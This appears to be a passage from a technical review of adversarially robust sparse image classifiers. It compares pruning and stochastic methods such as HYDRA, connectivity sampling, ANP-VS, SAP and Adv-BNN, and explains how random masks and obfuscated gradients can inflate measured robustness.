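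"Posterior" is a loose term here. In a true posterior, the loss is the negative log-probability of the labels, and the probabilities of all possible labels for an image sum to one. An attacker alters the image differently depending on which label is correct, so the probabilities in the adversarial loss belong to different images and can sum to less than one. The same is true of ANP-VS. Connectivity sampling may still be a good way to search for a sparse network, but the case for it rests on experiments rather than on Bayes' rule.

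### Connectivity sampling against pruning after training

Özdenizci and Legenstein first compared their sampling method with sparse networks whose connections never changed during adversarial training. Some of these networks had random connections, and others had the same number of connections in each layer as the sampling method had settled on. The sampling method, which rewires the network during training, did better than both, so the division of connections between layers can't explain its advantage.

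They also report better results than HYDRA, which prunes the lowest-scoring weights of a dense, adversarially trained network. *Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) compares the two methods. All the networks used the TRADES loss and a budget of 8/255, and those for CIFAR-10 also had 500,000 extra training images with machine-assigned labels. Each cell gives the accuracy of HYDRA followed by that of connectivity sampling, in per cent. Sparsity is measured over individual weights.

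| Dataset and network | Sparsity | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 90% | 80.5 / 80.9 | 50.0 / 49.6 | 45.5 / 45.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 99% | 73.2 / 74.0 | 41.9 / 42.3 | 37.2 / 37.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 90% | 83.7 / 84.8 | 55.6 / 54.0 | 51.7 / 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 99% | 75.6 / 76.9 | 47.4 / 45.1 | 42.8 / 40.2 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 90% | 89.2 / 89.4 | 52.8 / 53.7 | 45.5 / 44.9 |
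| SVHN, VGG-16 | 99% | 84.4 / 86.4 | 47.8 / 48.7 | 38.8 / 40.8 |
| SVHN, WideResNet-28-4 | 90% | 94.4 / 92.8 | 43.9 / 55.6 | 30.6 / 47.0 |
| SVHN, WideResNet-28-4 | 99% | 88.9 / 89.5 | 39.1 / 52.7 | 26.7 / 45.8 |

With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the methods are practically tied, but with the WideResNet, HYDRA leads by 1.9 and 2.6 points under AutoAttack. Connectivity sampling has a large lead only with the WideResNet on SVHN, probably more because the baseline failed than because of the sampling. At 90% sparsity, HYDRA's network in that setting classified 88.8% of images correctly under the single-step FGSM attack, 43.9% under 50 steps of PGD and 38.3% under 100 steps. This steep fall suggests the network had learned to defeat weak attacks without becoming robust.

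Under standard adversarial training, connectivity sampling does somewhat better. Li, Qiu and colleagues compared five architectures on CIFAR-10 at 99% sparsity. Sampling beat HYDRA on four of them, by 0.3 to 4.2 points, and lost by 1.2 points on the largest, WideResNet-34-10. It beat ADMM pruning on all five, by 3.2 to 8.7 points. The researchers do not name the attack they used for this comparison.

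Lei and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 by connectivity sampling. At 90% sparsity with standard adversarial training, robust accuracy was 37.8% after 70 passes through the training set, 33.6% after 90, 46.5% after 140 and 43.3% after 200. These changes within one training schedule are much larger than most gaps between methods, so a lead of one or two points means little without repeated runs. Lei and colleagues found that gradients in sparse networks are noisier and change faster than in dense ones. Blending in a weighted amount of an older gradient raised robust accuracy from 37.8% to 45.2% after 70 passes, but only from 43.3% to 44.6% after 200.

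Their clean accuracies for connectivity sampling on SVHN are the same, to one decimal place, as all four that Li, Qiu and colleagues report. The two papers probably share a source for them, so the figures don't count as independent confirmation.

None of these results shows that sparsity adds robustness. When Lei and colleagues trained sparse networks with connectivity sampling and their gradient correction on clean images only, clean accuracy was 92.6% at 90% sparsity and 87.1% at 99%, and robust accuracy was 0% at both levels. With adversarial training, raising sparsity from 90% to 99% lowered the AutoAttack accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks in the table by 7.6 to 9.6 points. The results do show that a network can be about as robust as a pruned one without ever having been dense.

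### Random competition within blocks

Panousis and colleagues change the units themselves. They drop the ReLU, so that each unit's output is a plain weighted sum of its inputs, and arrange the units in blocks, usually of two. The outputs h₁ and h₂ of a block determine each unit's chance of winning:

P(unit 1 wins) = exp(h₁) / (exp(h₁) + exp(h₂))

A local winner-takes-all network randomly draws a winner from each pair of competing units, passes on its output and sets the other to zero. If the outputs are 2 and 1, the next layer receives (2, 0) on about 73% of passes and (0, 1) on the rest. An attack that raises the second output to 2 makes both units equally likely to win. In convolutional layers, feature maps compete instead of single units.

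The training objective penalises winning probabilities that differ from an even split. A block with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 adds 0.11 nats to the penalty, and a block with a certain winner adds log 2, or 0.69. Training therefore tends to keep the choice random unless a more predictable winner lowers the classification loss by more than it adds to the penalty.

Half of the outputs in such a layer are always zero, but this is not pruning, because every unit keeps its weights and may win for another image. To infer which parts are unnecessary, Panousis and colleagues add an Indian buffet process prior. It is related to the beta-Bernoulli prior in ANP-VS, but it ranks the blocks:

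u_i ~ Beta(α, 1)

π_k = u₁ · u₂ · … · u_k

z_jk ~ Bernoulli(π_k)

In a fully connected layer, z_jk is 1 if input j reaches block k, and a block drops out when it has no inputs left. A convolutional layer has one variable z_k per block, which keeps or omits the whole block. Panousis and colleagues set α to 1, so each u_i averages one half. Before training, the average probability that a variable is 1 is therefore 1/2 for the first block, 1/4 for the second and about 1/1,000 for the tenth. Training can override these values for blocks that lower the loss enough.

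Unlike a finished ANP-VS network, this network still draws both the winning units and the connections at random. Panousis and colleagues run each image through it five times and average the class scores. Using more than five passes did not improve the results.

### The robustness claims

Panousis and colleagues trained a VGG-like network on clean CIFAR-10 images and attacked it with 200 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, or 7.9/255. They tried four designs for the output layer. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent.

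| Output layer | ReLU units | Competing units | Competing units and buffet prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 86.4 / 7.0 | 86.7 / 80.4 | 86.9 / 81.4 |
| Logistic | 86.5 / 0.6 | 83.0 / 70.1 | 83.7 / 73.8 |
| Ensemble of logistic outputs | 87.7 / 10.0 | 87.9 / 71.2 | 88.2 / 80.6 |
| Error-correcting code | 86.6 / 9.9 | 86.3 / 72.0 | 87.2 / 82.6 |

The softmax network with the prior also kept 86% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that causes an error. Blocks of four units performed much worse. With the error-correcting output, accuracy fell to 51.0% on clean images and 46.0% under PGD. Each of the four units won about a quarter of the time regardless of the image's class, so which unit won carried little information about the class.

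The robust accuracies for blocks of two are unusually high for networks trained without adversarial examples. The best exceed those of every adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's list at 8/255. Adversarial training barely changed the competing networks' accuracy under attack. After training on FGSM examples, the softmax version with the prior scored 82.5% under 20 steps of PGD, only 1.1 points more than it had scored under 200 steps without that training. The ReLU version rose from 7.0% to 20.0%.

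Most of the effect seems to come from randomness. On MNIST, with the softmax output, a budget of 0.3 and 500 steps of PGD, the ReLU network scored 8.2%. Blocks in which the larger output always won scored 30.2%. Choosing the winner at random raised this to 90.0%, and drawing the connections at random while the larger output still always won gave 89.0%. Doing both gave 93.5%.

The gain from the buffet prior on CIFAR-10, between 1.0 and 10.6 points, is weak evidence for pruning because the prior does two things at once. It makes some connections improbable and adds a second source of randomness at test time, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects. Testing a network with its connections fixed after training would show how much removing connections contributes. Panousis and colleagues list 0.77 million parameters for their softmax network and 45.9 million for Mądry's, but the two networks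 have different architectures, so the difference doesn't measure pruning either.

Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis dropped the buffet prior but kept the random competition in a follow-up paper, *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (2021). They trained WideResNet-34 networks of three widths on PGD examples from CIFAR-10, and tested them at a perturbation size of 8/255 with a single random pass per image. The narrowest network had 81.87% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 49.24% for the same architecture with ReLU units. The widest had 84.3%, compared with 55.78%.

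Under AutoAttack the three networks scored 74.71%, 81.22% and 82.60%, while the best competing method in the paper's table scored 65.88%. Panousis and colleagues then ran APGD with Croce and Hein's averaging over 20 gradients, which gives the attacker a steadier direction. Under the more damaging of two APGD versions, the two wider networks scored 77.65% and 79.00%, about 3.6 points less than under AutoAttack. They call this loss negligible. But they ran these tests themselves, and random networks are hard to attack properly, so the scores may greatly overstate robustness. This version removes no connections or blocks, so even accurate scores would support random competition rather than pruning.

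The three Bayesian approaches differ in where they use randomness and in what they remove:

| Method | Random during training | Random at test time | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP-VS | Keep probabilities and channel masks | Nothing | Whole channels, after training |
| Connectivity sampling | Noise in the updates and the choice of new connections | Nothing | Single weights, throughout training |
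| Winner-takes-all with a buffet prior | Winners, and connections or blocks | Winners, and connections or blocks | Connections in fully connected layers and blocks in convolutional ones, each with a learned probability |

Li, Qiu and colleagues say that connectivity sampling can't be used to remove channels. It helps with testing because an attacker faces one fixed network, so a standard attack computes the gradient of the same function that classifies the image.

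### Sparse connections in spiking networks

Özdenizci and Legenstein later co-wrote *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues, 2025), which studies spiking networks, a type of network attractive for its low energy use. Units in these networks exchange brief all-or-nothing signals, called spikes, over a series of time steps. Each unit adds its weighted inputs to a running total, sends a spike when the total passes a threshold, and then resets to zero. With a threshold of 1 and a constant input of 0.4, a unit fires at the third and sixth of eight steps. With an input of 0.6 it fires four times, so the firing rate can stand in for the output of a ReLU unit.

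Their method is not Bayesian, and it prunes before the network becomes a spiking one:

1. They train a dense conventional network with TRADES at a budget of 2/255.
2. They learn an importance score for each weight on adversarial examples, remove the lowest-scoring weights and fine-tune the rest. HYDRA removes the same share from every layer, and HARP also learns how much to remove from each.
3. They replace the ReLU units with spiking ones, keep the remaining weights, and set each layer's threshold from the inputs that its units receive on training images.
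4. They fine-tune the weights and thresholds on adversarial examples with the connections frozen.

A spike is a sudden jump, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training and attacks both use a smooth approximation of the gradient instead, and an attack with a poor approximation can fail even when the network is not robust. Schmolli and colleagues therefore attacked each image with several approximations and counted it as safe only if every attack failed. On Tiny-ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, this lowered the measured robust accuracy of a network with 90% of its weights removed from 15.7%, under an attack designed for spiking networks, to 9.2%.

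The CIFAR-10 results below are for 10 steps of this combined PGD attack at 8/255, four times the training budget.

| Spiking network | Weights removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0% | 92.0% | 27.9% |
| HYDRA | 70% | 90.9% | 28.2% |
| HYDRA | 90% | 89.5% | 26.1% |
| HARP | 99% | 85.2% | 22.9% |
| HYDRA | 99% | 69.1% | 15.3% |
| Smallest weights removed | 99% | 44.9% | 9.2% |

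Removing 70% of the weights did not reduce robust accuracy, and the 0.3-point gain is too small to suggest that pruning improved it. At 99% sparsity, letting sparsity vary between layers gave 7.6 points more robust accuracy and 16.1 points more clean accuracy than keeping it uniform. On Tiny-ImageNet at 2/255, robust accuracy was 25.8% for the dense network, 26.1% with half the weights removed and 19.6% with 95% removed. Stronger training raised robust accuracy more than any choice of mask did. Training the original CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 instead of 2/255 raised the robust accuracy of the spiking network at 90% sparsity from 26.1% to 40.0%, though clean accuracy fell to 83.2%.

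Schmolli and colleagues also tested whether a good pattern of connections is enough by itself. They took the pattern HYDRA found at 90% sparsity, discarded the weights, and adversarially trained a spiking network with those connections from scratch. Its robust accuracy was 9.7%, compared with 11.9% for a network with random connections and 26.1% for the network that had kept its weights. Training spiking networks from scratch is difficult, which may have hidden some benefit of the pattern. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that robust pruning works mainly by finding the right connections. Schmolli and colleagues kept the connections frozen during fine-tuning, and suggest letting them rewire as an extension.

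## Why a random mask can make a network look more robust than it is

A beta-Bernoulli mask is random during training, and it stays random afterwards unless the designer replaces each entry with its mean. Randomness at test time can make PGD fail even if the network is no more robust, because each pass gives the attacker a different gradient. How much this affects the ANP-VS results depends on whether Madaan and colleagues used random masks or the mean mask when they attacked the network.

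### Gradients for the wrong mask

At each step, PGD computes the gradient for the mask the network has just drawn. The network then classifies the finished image with a new mask, or averages its class scores over several masks. Either way, the attacker has fitted the image to masks the network is no longer using.

Suppose a network has two equally likely masks and averages its scores over both. The attacker may change one pixel value by δ, up to 0.1 in either direction. The margin by which the correct class leads is

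mask A: 0.35 − 12δ

mask B: 0.35 + 4δ

average: 0.35 − 4δ

At δ = 0.1 the average margin is −0.05, so the network misclassifies the image. But an attack that uses one random mask per step rarely finds this image. The loss rises with the pixel value under mask A and falls under mask B. A's gradient is three times as large, but PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, so it discards this difference and is equally likely to move up or down. With steps of 0.025, it moves randomly among nine values from −0.1 to 0.1. After many steps it is equally likely to stop at any of them, only one of which fools the network, and running the attack for longer does not improve these odds.

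The attacker can fix this by averaging the gradients before taking the sign. The average of −12 and 4 is −4, so the margin falls as δ rises, and four upward steps bring it to 0.1. With many possible masks, the attacker estimates the average from a random sample. In this example, ten draws at the first step give the right direction if at least three of them are mask A, which has a probability of about 95%.

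In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) recommend this averaging, known as expectation over transformation, for attacking random defences. They call gradients "obfuscated" when the defence's design makes them mislead an attack. The causes are randomness, operations with no usable derivative, and very deep computations whose gradients vanish or explode.

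An attacker can also average the network's predictions first and then compute the gradient of the loss on that average. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, recommend this version, because averaging the losses can lead the attack to an image that the network still classifies correctly. Suppose there are two classes and two masks. For one altered image, the correct class gets a probability of 0.01 under one mask and 0.995 under the other. For a second image, it gets 0.4 under both. The first image has the higher average loss (2.31 against 0.92), but the network still classifies it correctly because the average probability is 0.5025. The second image fools the network, and it has the higher loss when the predictions are averaged first (0.92 against 0.69).

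### Stochastic activation pruning

The best-known random mask defence is stochastic activation pruning, or SAP. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) designed it for trained networks in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*. Each time the network processes an image, SAP sets some of the outputs in every layer to zero and enlarges the rest. SAP doesn't save memory because it removes nothing permanently.

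SAP favours large outputs. If a layer's outputs have absolute values |h₁|, |h₂| and so on, the chance of picking output j in one draw is

p_j = |h_j| / Σₖ |h_k|

SAP makes r draws with replacement and keeps every output it picks at least once. It therefore keeps output j with probability q_j = 1 − (1 − p_j)^r, and it divides each kept output by its q_j. In a layer with outputs 4, 3, 2 and 1 and four draws, the largest has an 87% chance of being kept and the smallest 34%. When the smallest is kept, its value becomes 1/0.34, or about 2.9, so its average over many passes is still 1.

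Dhillon and colleagues tested SAP mostly with the single-step FGSM attack, and they averaged the gradient over random draws. On CIFAR-10, they added SAP to a ResNet-20 already trained on 80% clean and 20% adversarial images. Clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 74.1%. Accuracy under attack was about the same for small changes but rose 7.8 points at a budget of 16/255 and 7.9 points at 32/255. Ordinary dropout, which ignores the size of the outputs, gave little protection.

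The same year, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven, including SAP, relied on obfuscated gradients. They reported that SAP without adversarial training fell to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47% accuracy at the same budget.

That result for SAP was faulty. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that the 2018 reimplementation classified each image from a single random pass, whereas SAP averages over many. Athalye and colleagues had also weakened the defence by doubling the number of draws to keep clean accuracy at about 83%. With the intended number of draws and an average over 100 passes, SAP withstood the 2018 attack. Even after more than 10,000 steps, the attack produced the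 targeted wrong class on fewer than half of the images.

Dhillon and Carlini then attacked the original network without SAP and transferred the altered images to the defended one. This succeeded on 70% of images, more than the direct attack, even though a direct attack has more information and should do better. This suggested that SAP was hiding a useful gradient, so they ran each image through the defended network with its random zeros but computed the gradient as if SAP were absent, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

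The new attack works because SAP's scaling preserves the average of each output. The undefended network is therefore close to the average of all the masked networks, and its gradient contains no noise. Averaging gradients over sampled masks approximates the same gradient but, at least in the 2018 attack, not closely enough to defeat the correct version of SAP. Gradient averaging is a necessary test for a random mask, but passing it does not prove that the network is robust. Dhillon and Carlini warn, however, that taking the gradient from a different network often weakens an attack.

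### The five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence may be obfuscating its gradients:

1. A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
2. An attack without access to the gradient does better than one with access.
3. An attack with no limit on the changes still fails on some images.
4. Random search finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
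5. A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

They cautioned that the list may not cover every case, but researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof of real robustness. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) describes such checks as a requirement in research on random defences.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Parametric noise injection adds random noise to a network's weights or internal outputs and learns the noise's strength during adversarial training. This defense shows none of the five signs. In their tests on 100 ImageNet classes, at a budget of 4/255, adding noise to a ResNet-50's weights raised robust accuracy under ordinary PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. But when they averaged 25 gradients at each step, the noisy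 network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise.

All 16 combinations of network, budget and type of noise that they tried looked more robust than their baselines under ordinary PGD and less robust once the attack averaged its gradients. The noise also raised accuracy on clean images, from 78.12% to 82.02% in the example above. A defence of this kind can therefore improve both published figures, clean accuracy and accuracy under ordinary PGD, while making the network easier to attack.

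### Adv-BNN

Adv-BNN, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2018, combines adversarial training with random weights. It learns a normal distribution for each weight, draws new weights on every pass and averages the predictions. Madaan and colleagues used it as the adversarially trained Bayesian network in their comparison with ANP-VS.

Liu and colleagues drew new weights at every PGD step to allow for the randomness, but each step still followed the gradient of a single draw, as in the two-mask example. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, averaged the gradient over several draws instead. He tested the published networks with 150-step attacks on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. He also retuned the ordinary adversarially trained network, which made it a stronger baseline. The table gives accuracy in per cent at two budgets on the 0–1 scale.

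| Network | Clean | 0.035, one draw per step | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one draw per step | 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 53.9 | 30.6 | – | 10.8 | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 8.6 |
| Adv-BNN trained with the averaged attack | 53.2 | 38.2 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 13.4 |

The ordinary network has no randomness, so there is nothing to average. Under the original attack, Adv-BNN led it by 7.0 points at the smaller budget and 10.3 at the larger. Under the averaged attack, Adv-BNN trailed by 0.3 and 2.2 points. Training Adv-BNN with the averaged attack put it ahead again by 0.6 and 2.6 points, but Zimmermann notes that the choice of settings could explain a lead that small. He tested only one dataset because the published code for the others had problems. He also averaged gradients rather than predictions, so a stronger attack might lower the Adv-BNN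 figures further.

These results cast doubt on Adv-BNN's 2.02-point lead over plain adversarial training in the ANP-VS paper. Madaan and colleagues do not mention averaging gradients over random draws in their attack. If they used only one draw per step, the attack could account for the whole difference.

### Attacking Bayes

Feng and colleagues asked whether Bayesian networks resist attack without adversarial training, as several papers had claimed. They tested four ways of approximating the posterior over a network's weights:

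- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws complete sets of weights from a close approximation to the true posterior, but is practical only for small networks.
- Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout switched on at test time and averages over the random masks.
- Parameter-space variational inference learns a separate normal distribution for each weight.
- Function-space variational inference compares the distributions of the functions that the networks compute instead of the distributions of their weights.

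The attacker knew the model and could draw from its posterior. Each of the 40 PGD steps used the average prediction of ten draws, and the network classified the altered image by averaging predictions from 100 draws. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ResNet-18 networks with the last three methods scored between 4.2% and 5.3%, while an ordinary network scored 4.7%. Monte Carlo dropout, the closest of these methods to a random pruning mask, scored lowest. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, tested on a small network on MNIST, scored 0.6% at a budget of 0.3, compared with 1.1% for an ordinary network.

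Two further tasks used the networks' uncertainty. In the first, the network had to reject adversarial images by refusing to classify any image it was unsure about. Feng and colleagues averaged its accuracy over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. The best possible score was about 87.5%, and random rejection would score 50%. Their strongest attack first made the network misclassify the image and then made it confident in the wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced all three methods to about 20%, which means the networks mostly rejected clean images. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better on MNIST, scoring 60%.

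The second task was to reject images from a different dataset, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker altered only these images and could make the network more certain about them than about images from its own dataset. The attack lowered the CIFAR-10 networks' scores from 77–81% to about 15%.

Feng and colleagues also traced the earlier claims of robustness to errors in the published code. One error was a double softmax. The softmax function turns class scores into probabilities, and standard attack software applies it automatically. A Bayesian network usually outputs probabilities already, so the software applied softmax a second time. With two classes, this turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.73, which distorts the loss that the attack is meant to raise.

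Carbone and colleagues reported 97.0% accuracy on MNIST under PGD for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Their code applied softmax twice, averaged gradients instead of predictions, and produced class scores so large that many gradients became zero. After corrections, accuracy fell to 2.2%. Zhang and colleagues proposed a penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust, but their attack used a single random network and a step size at least 10,000 times too large. Correcting the evaluation lowered accuracy from 11.4% to 4.2% at a budget of 0.16. Smith and Gal claimed that uncertainty could reveal adversarial images. Their code clipped the noisy comparison images incorrectly and let the network use statistics of each test batch, which may have helped it tell clean and altered images apart.

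These experiments do not test ANP-VS, whose training includes adversarial examples. But they show that we can't simply assume its robustness comes from the Bayesian mask, and that a mistake in the attack can easily produce a high robustness score.

### Which mask Madaan and colleagues attacked

The formulas in the ANP-VS paper describe the attack during training, when the mask is random. For the final tests, Madaan and colleagues report the number of PGD steps, the step size and the budget, but don't say whether the mask was random or averaged. The attack commands published with their code set the same quantities and have no option for the number of masks to average over, so they don't show which was used either.

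Madaan and colleagues more likely attacked the network with an averaged mask than a random one. They took their mask and pruning threshold from Lee and colleagues, who replace each surviving entry with its mean keep probability after training. If Madaan and colleagues also did this before the attack, the network was deterministic and PGD could use its exact gradient. Randomness in the mask would then not have affected the reported 56.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

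If the mask was still random, the size of the error would depend on the keep probabilities. Removing 76.5% of a layer's 512 channels leaves about 120. If each has a keep probability of 0.99, about one is off on a typical pass, and the gradient changes little from one mask to the next. At 0.9, about 12 are off, and the gradient changes more. Adv-BNN, which redraws every weight, lost 7.3 points at the smaller budget when Zimmermann averaged the gradients. ANP-VS would probably lose less, but its lead over pretrained adversarial training is only 3.96 points.

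### What the tests of ANP-VS rule out

Madaan and colleagues checked their result in four ways, first by running PGD for longer. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.17% after 100 steps and 56.16% after 1,000, so this version of PGD gains nothing from more steps. That is reassuring only for a deterministic network. Each step was 0.007 and the budget was 0.03, so five steps in one direction take a pixel value from the centre of its range to the edge. Earlier gradients therefore have little effect on the final perturbation, and extra steps don't average out the noise. Adv-BNN's accuracy in the same test was just as steady, at 51.81% and 51.80%, and SAP withstood more than 10,000 steps of an attack that used the wrong gradient.

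The second check varied the budget:

| Budget | Pretrained adversarial training | ANP-VS | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.55% | 72.33% | 1.78 |
| 0.03 | 52.25% | 56.21% | 3.96 |
| 0.05 | 37.11% | 40.89% | 3.78 |
| 0.07 | 24.03% | 26.90% | 2.87 |

Accuracy falls steadily as the perturbation budget grows, so the gradient carries useful information and the fifth warning sign is absent. The lead also persists at budgets larger than the one used in training. But the largest budget tested is about 18/255, far too small to show whether an unlimited attack would reduce accuracy to zero.

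The third check was the transfer attack from a separate network. ANP-VS scored 71.44% under it, so the direct attack did much more damage. This rules out severe masking, in which the network's own gradient is less useful to an attacker than a separate network's. The check is weaker than the one that exposed SAP, where the attacker's network had the same weights as the defended one. An equivalent test for ANP-VS would attack the network with its averaged mask and transfer the images to the version with random masks.

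The last check plotted the loss around an image. The surface was smoother for ANP-VS than for adversarial training, and Madaan and colleagues conclude that their method is not susceptible to gradient obfuscation. A smooth surface makes it unlikely that the gradient changes erratically between nearby points, but the plot covers only two directions in a space with 3,072 dimensions. The text describes these directions as following the sign of the gradient, while the caption calls them random, and most random directions have little effect on the loss. A surface can also look smooth because it is nearly flat, which happens when an overconfident network's gradient vanishes.

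Parametric noise injection passed all five of Athalye and colleagues' checks and still lost its advantage, so these results cannot establish whether a network with a random mask is as robust as it looks. They are better evidence when the network is deterministic. They make it unlikely that the robustness of ANP-VS is mostly an illusion, but it could still be a few points lower than reported, and its lead over the baseline is only a few points.

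### Tests that could settle it

All of these checks use PGD or a plot of the loss, so they don't test the network against AutoAttack's other loss functions and search methods. If the mask is averaged, the standard version of AutoAttack can be used directly. Both the masked network and the one from pretrained adversarial training would probably lose some accuracy, so the important result would be the masked network's lead under the same attack. Such drops in accuracy can change a ranking, as they did for connectivity sampling and HYDRA with VGG-16 on SVHN at 90% sparsity.

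If the mask is random, the tester should average the network's predictions over many masks, both when computing the gradient and when classifying the resulting adversarial example. To check that the average uses enough masks, the tester can add more until accuracy stops falling. Since an averaged attack failed to break SAP, the tester should also try gradients from the network with its mean mask and from the same weights with every channel switched on.

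An attack designed for ANP-VS could also exploit its vulnerability penalty. Training suppresses the feature distortions that PGD causes by raising the classification loss, but other changes within the budget might distort the features more. An attacker could first maximise the difference between the clean and altered features in the surviving channels, then run PGD from the resulting image. If this lowered accuracy much more for ANP-VS than for pretrained adversarial training, the penalty would have made the network resist one attack rather than keep its features stable.

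## Masks learned without a prior, and how pruned networks fare under standard attacks

Most robust pruning methods use no prior. The designer fixes the number of weights to keep, and the method searches for the weights that matter most under attack. The finished mask has no random entries, so a tester can run an unmodified AutoAttack on the network. Several groups have published their code, which lets researchers compare many methods under the same attack.

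### How the methods choose weights

HYDRA starts from a dense, adversarially trained network and searches for a mask while the weights stay fixed. Each weight θ_j has a score s_j. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, write the search as

minimise over s: average over i of [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ ⊙ M(s, k), xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

The mask M(s, k) has ones for the k highest scores and zeros elsewhere. The scores start in proportion to the sizes of the weights, so the search begins from the mask that magnitude pruning would produce.

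A small change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. HYDRA therefore treats the derivative of the mask as 1. The gradient for the score s_j is then θ_j · h_j, where h_j is the rate at which the adversarial loss rises with the weight in position j. The scores of removed weights also have gradients, so those weights can return. Suppose a kept weight of 0.5 has a score of 0.108 and h = 1, while a removed weight of 0.3 has a score of 0.100 and h = −2. With a step size of 0.01, the first score falls to 0.103 and the second rises to 0.106. If the cutoff lies between the new scores, the removed weight replaces the kept one. After the search, HYDRA fine-tunes the surviving weights on adversarial examples.

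The gradient for a beta-Bernoulli mask has a similar form, but HYDRA has no counterpart to the KL penalty. In ANP-VS, that penalty sets how much benefit a channel must bring to be kept, which determines how many channels remain. HYDRA instead fixes the number of weights in advance and keeps the highest-ranked ones.

HARP (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2023) learns scores the same way HYDRA does. It also adds penalty terms that let it adjust each layer's sparsity, which HYDRA keeps uniform.

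MAD, short for Masking Adversarial Damage, estimates the harm from removing a weight using the curvature of the adversarial loss. The basic calculation uses a quadratic to approximate the loss near the trained weights. At a minimum the slope is zero, so setting a weight θ_j to zero raises the loss by about ½ · H_jj · θ_j², where H_jj is the curvature in the direction of that weight. Removing a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 50 would raise the loss by about 0.25, while removing a weight of 0.4 with a curvature of 1 would raise it by about 0.08. Pruning based on curvature would therefore remove the larger weight, whereas magnitude pruning would keep it and remove the smaller one.

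ADMM pruning keeps a second, sparse copy z of the weights and a running record u of the difference between the two. It repeats three steps:

1. Train θ on the adversarial loss plus (ρ/2) · ‖θ − z + u‖², where ρ sets how strongly the penalty pulls the weights towards the sparse copy.
2. Set z to θ + u, with all but the k largest entries replaced by zero.
3. Add θ − z to u.

Suppose the weights are 0.9, −0.5 and 0.2, and at most two can be nonzero. The first projection sets the third weight to zero, and u stores the difference of 0.2. If the adversarial loss keeps that weight at 0.2 despite the penalty's pull toward zero, u grows to 0.4 in the next round. In the round after that, θ + u is 0.6, which exceeds 0.5, so the projection keeps the third weight and drops the second. A smaller weight can therefore replace a larger one if the adversarial loss keeps the penalty from shrinking it. At the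 end, ADMM pruning removes the smallest weights and fine-tunes the rest.

TwinRep comes from Li, Qiu and colleagues, whose paper also compared HYDRA with connectivity sampling. It trains each weight as a product of two numbers, θ = a · b, and then prunes by magnitude. Piras and colleagues liken the effect to weight decay. If training applies ordinary weight decay to a and b, it penalizes a² + b², which has a minimum of 2|θ| for a given θ. Unlike the pull of a penalty on θ², the pull of this minimum penalty doesn't weaken as θ approaches zero, so small weights shrink further and removing them does less damage.

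### Flying Bird and robust overfitting

During adversarial training, robust accuracy often peaks and then falls on the test images, even as it keeps rising on the training images. Researchers call this robust overfitting. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed sparsity as a remedy in *Sparsity Winning Twice*.

The Flying Bird method starts with random connections and trains a sparse network throughout. Every 2,000 updates, it removes the smallest weights and activates an equal number of missing ones, choosing those for which the loss has the largest gradient. The new weights start at zero. The share replaced begins at 50% and shrinks during training. Connectivity sampling also rewires the network as it trains, but chooses new connections at random.

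A variant, Flying Bird+, lets the sparsity change. It prunes more when the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on held-out images has grown in most of the last five epochs (passes through the training set). It regrows more when the validation loss has stopped changing.

The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-out validation images, and "final" is the network after 200 epochs. The sparsity listed for Flying Bird+ is its starting value.

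| Network | Weights removed | Best | Final | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0% | 51.10% | 43.61% | 7.49 |
| Flying Bird+ | 80% | 51.70% | 47.51% | 4.19 |
| Flying Bird+ | 90% | 50.88% | 49.27% | 1.61 |
| Flying Bird | 90% | 50.97% | 48.10% | 2.87 |
| Random pruning | 90% | 47.09% | 44.97% | 2.12 |
| Smaller dense network of equal size | – | 46.81% | 45.48% | 1.33 |

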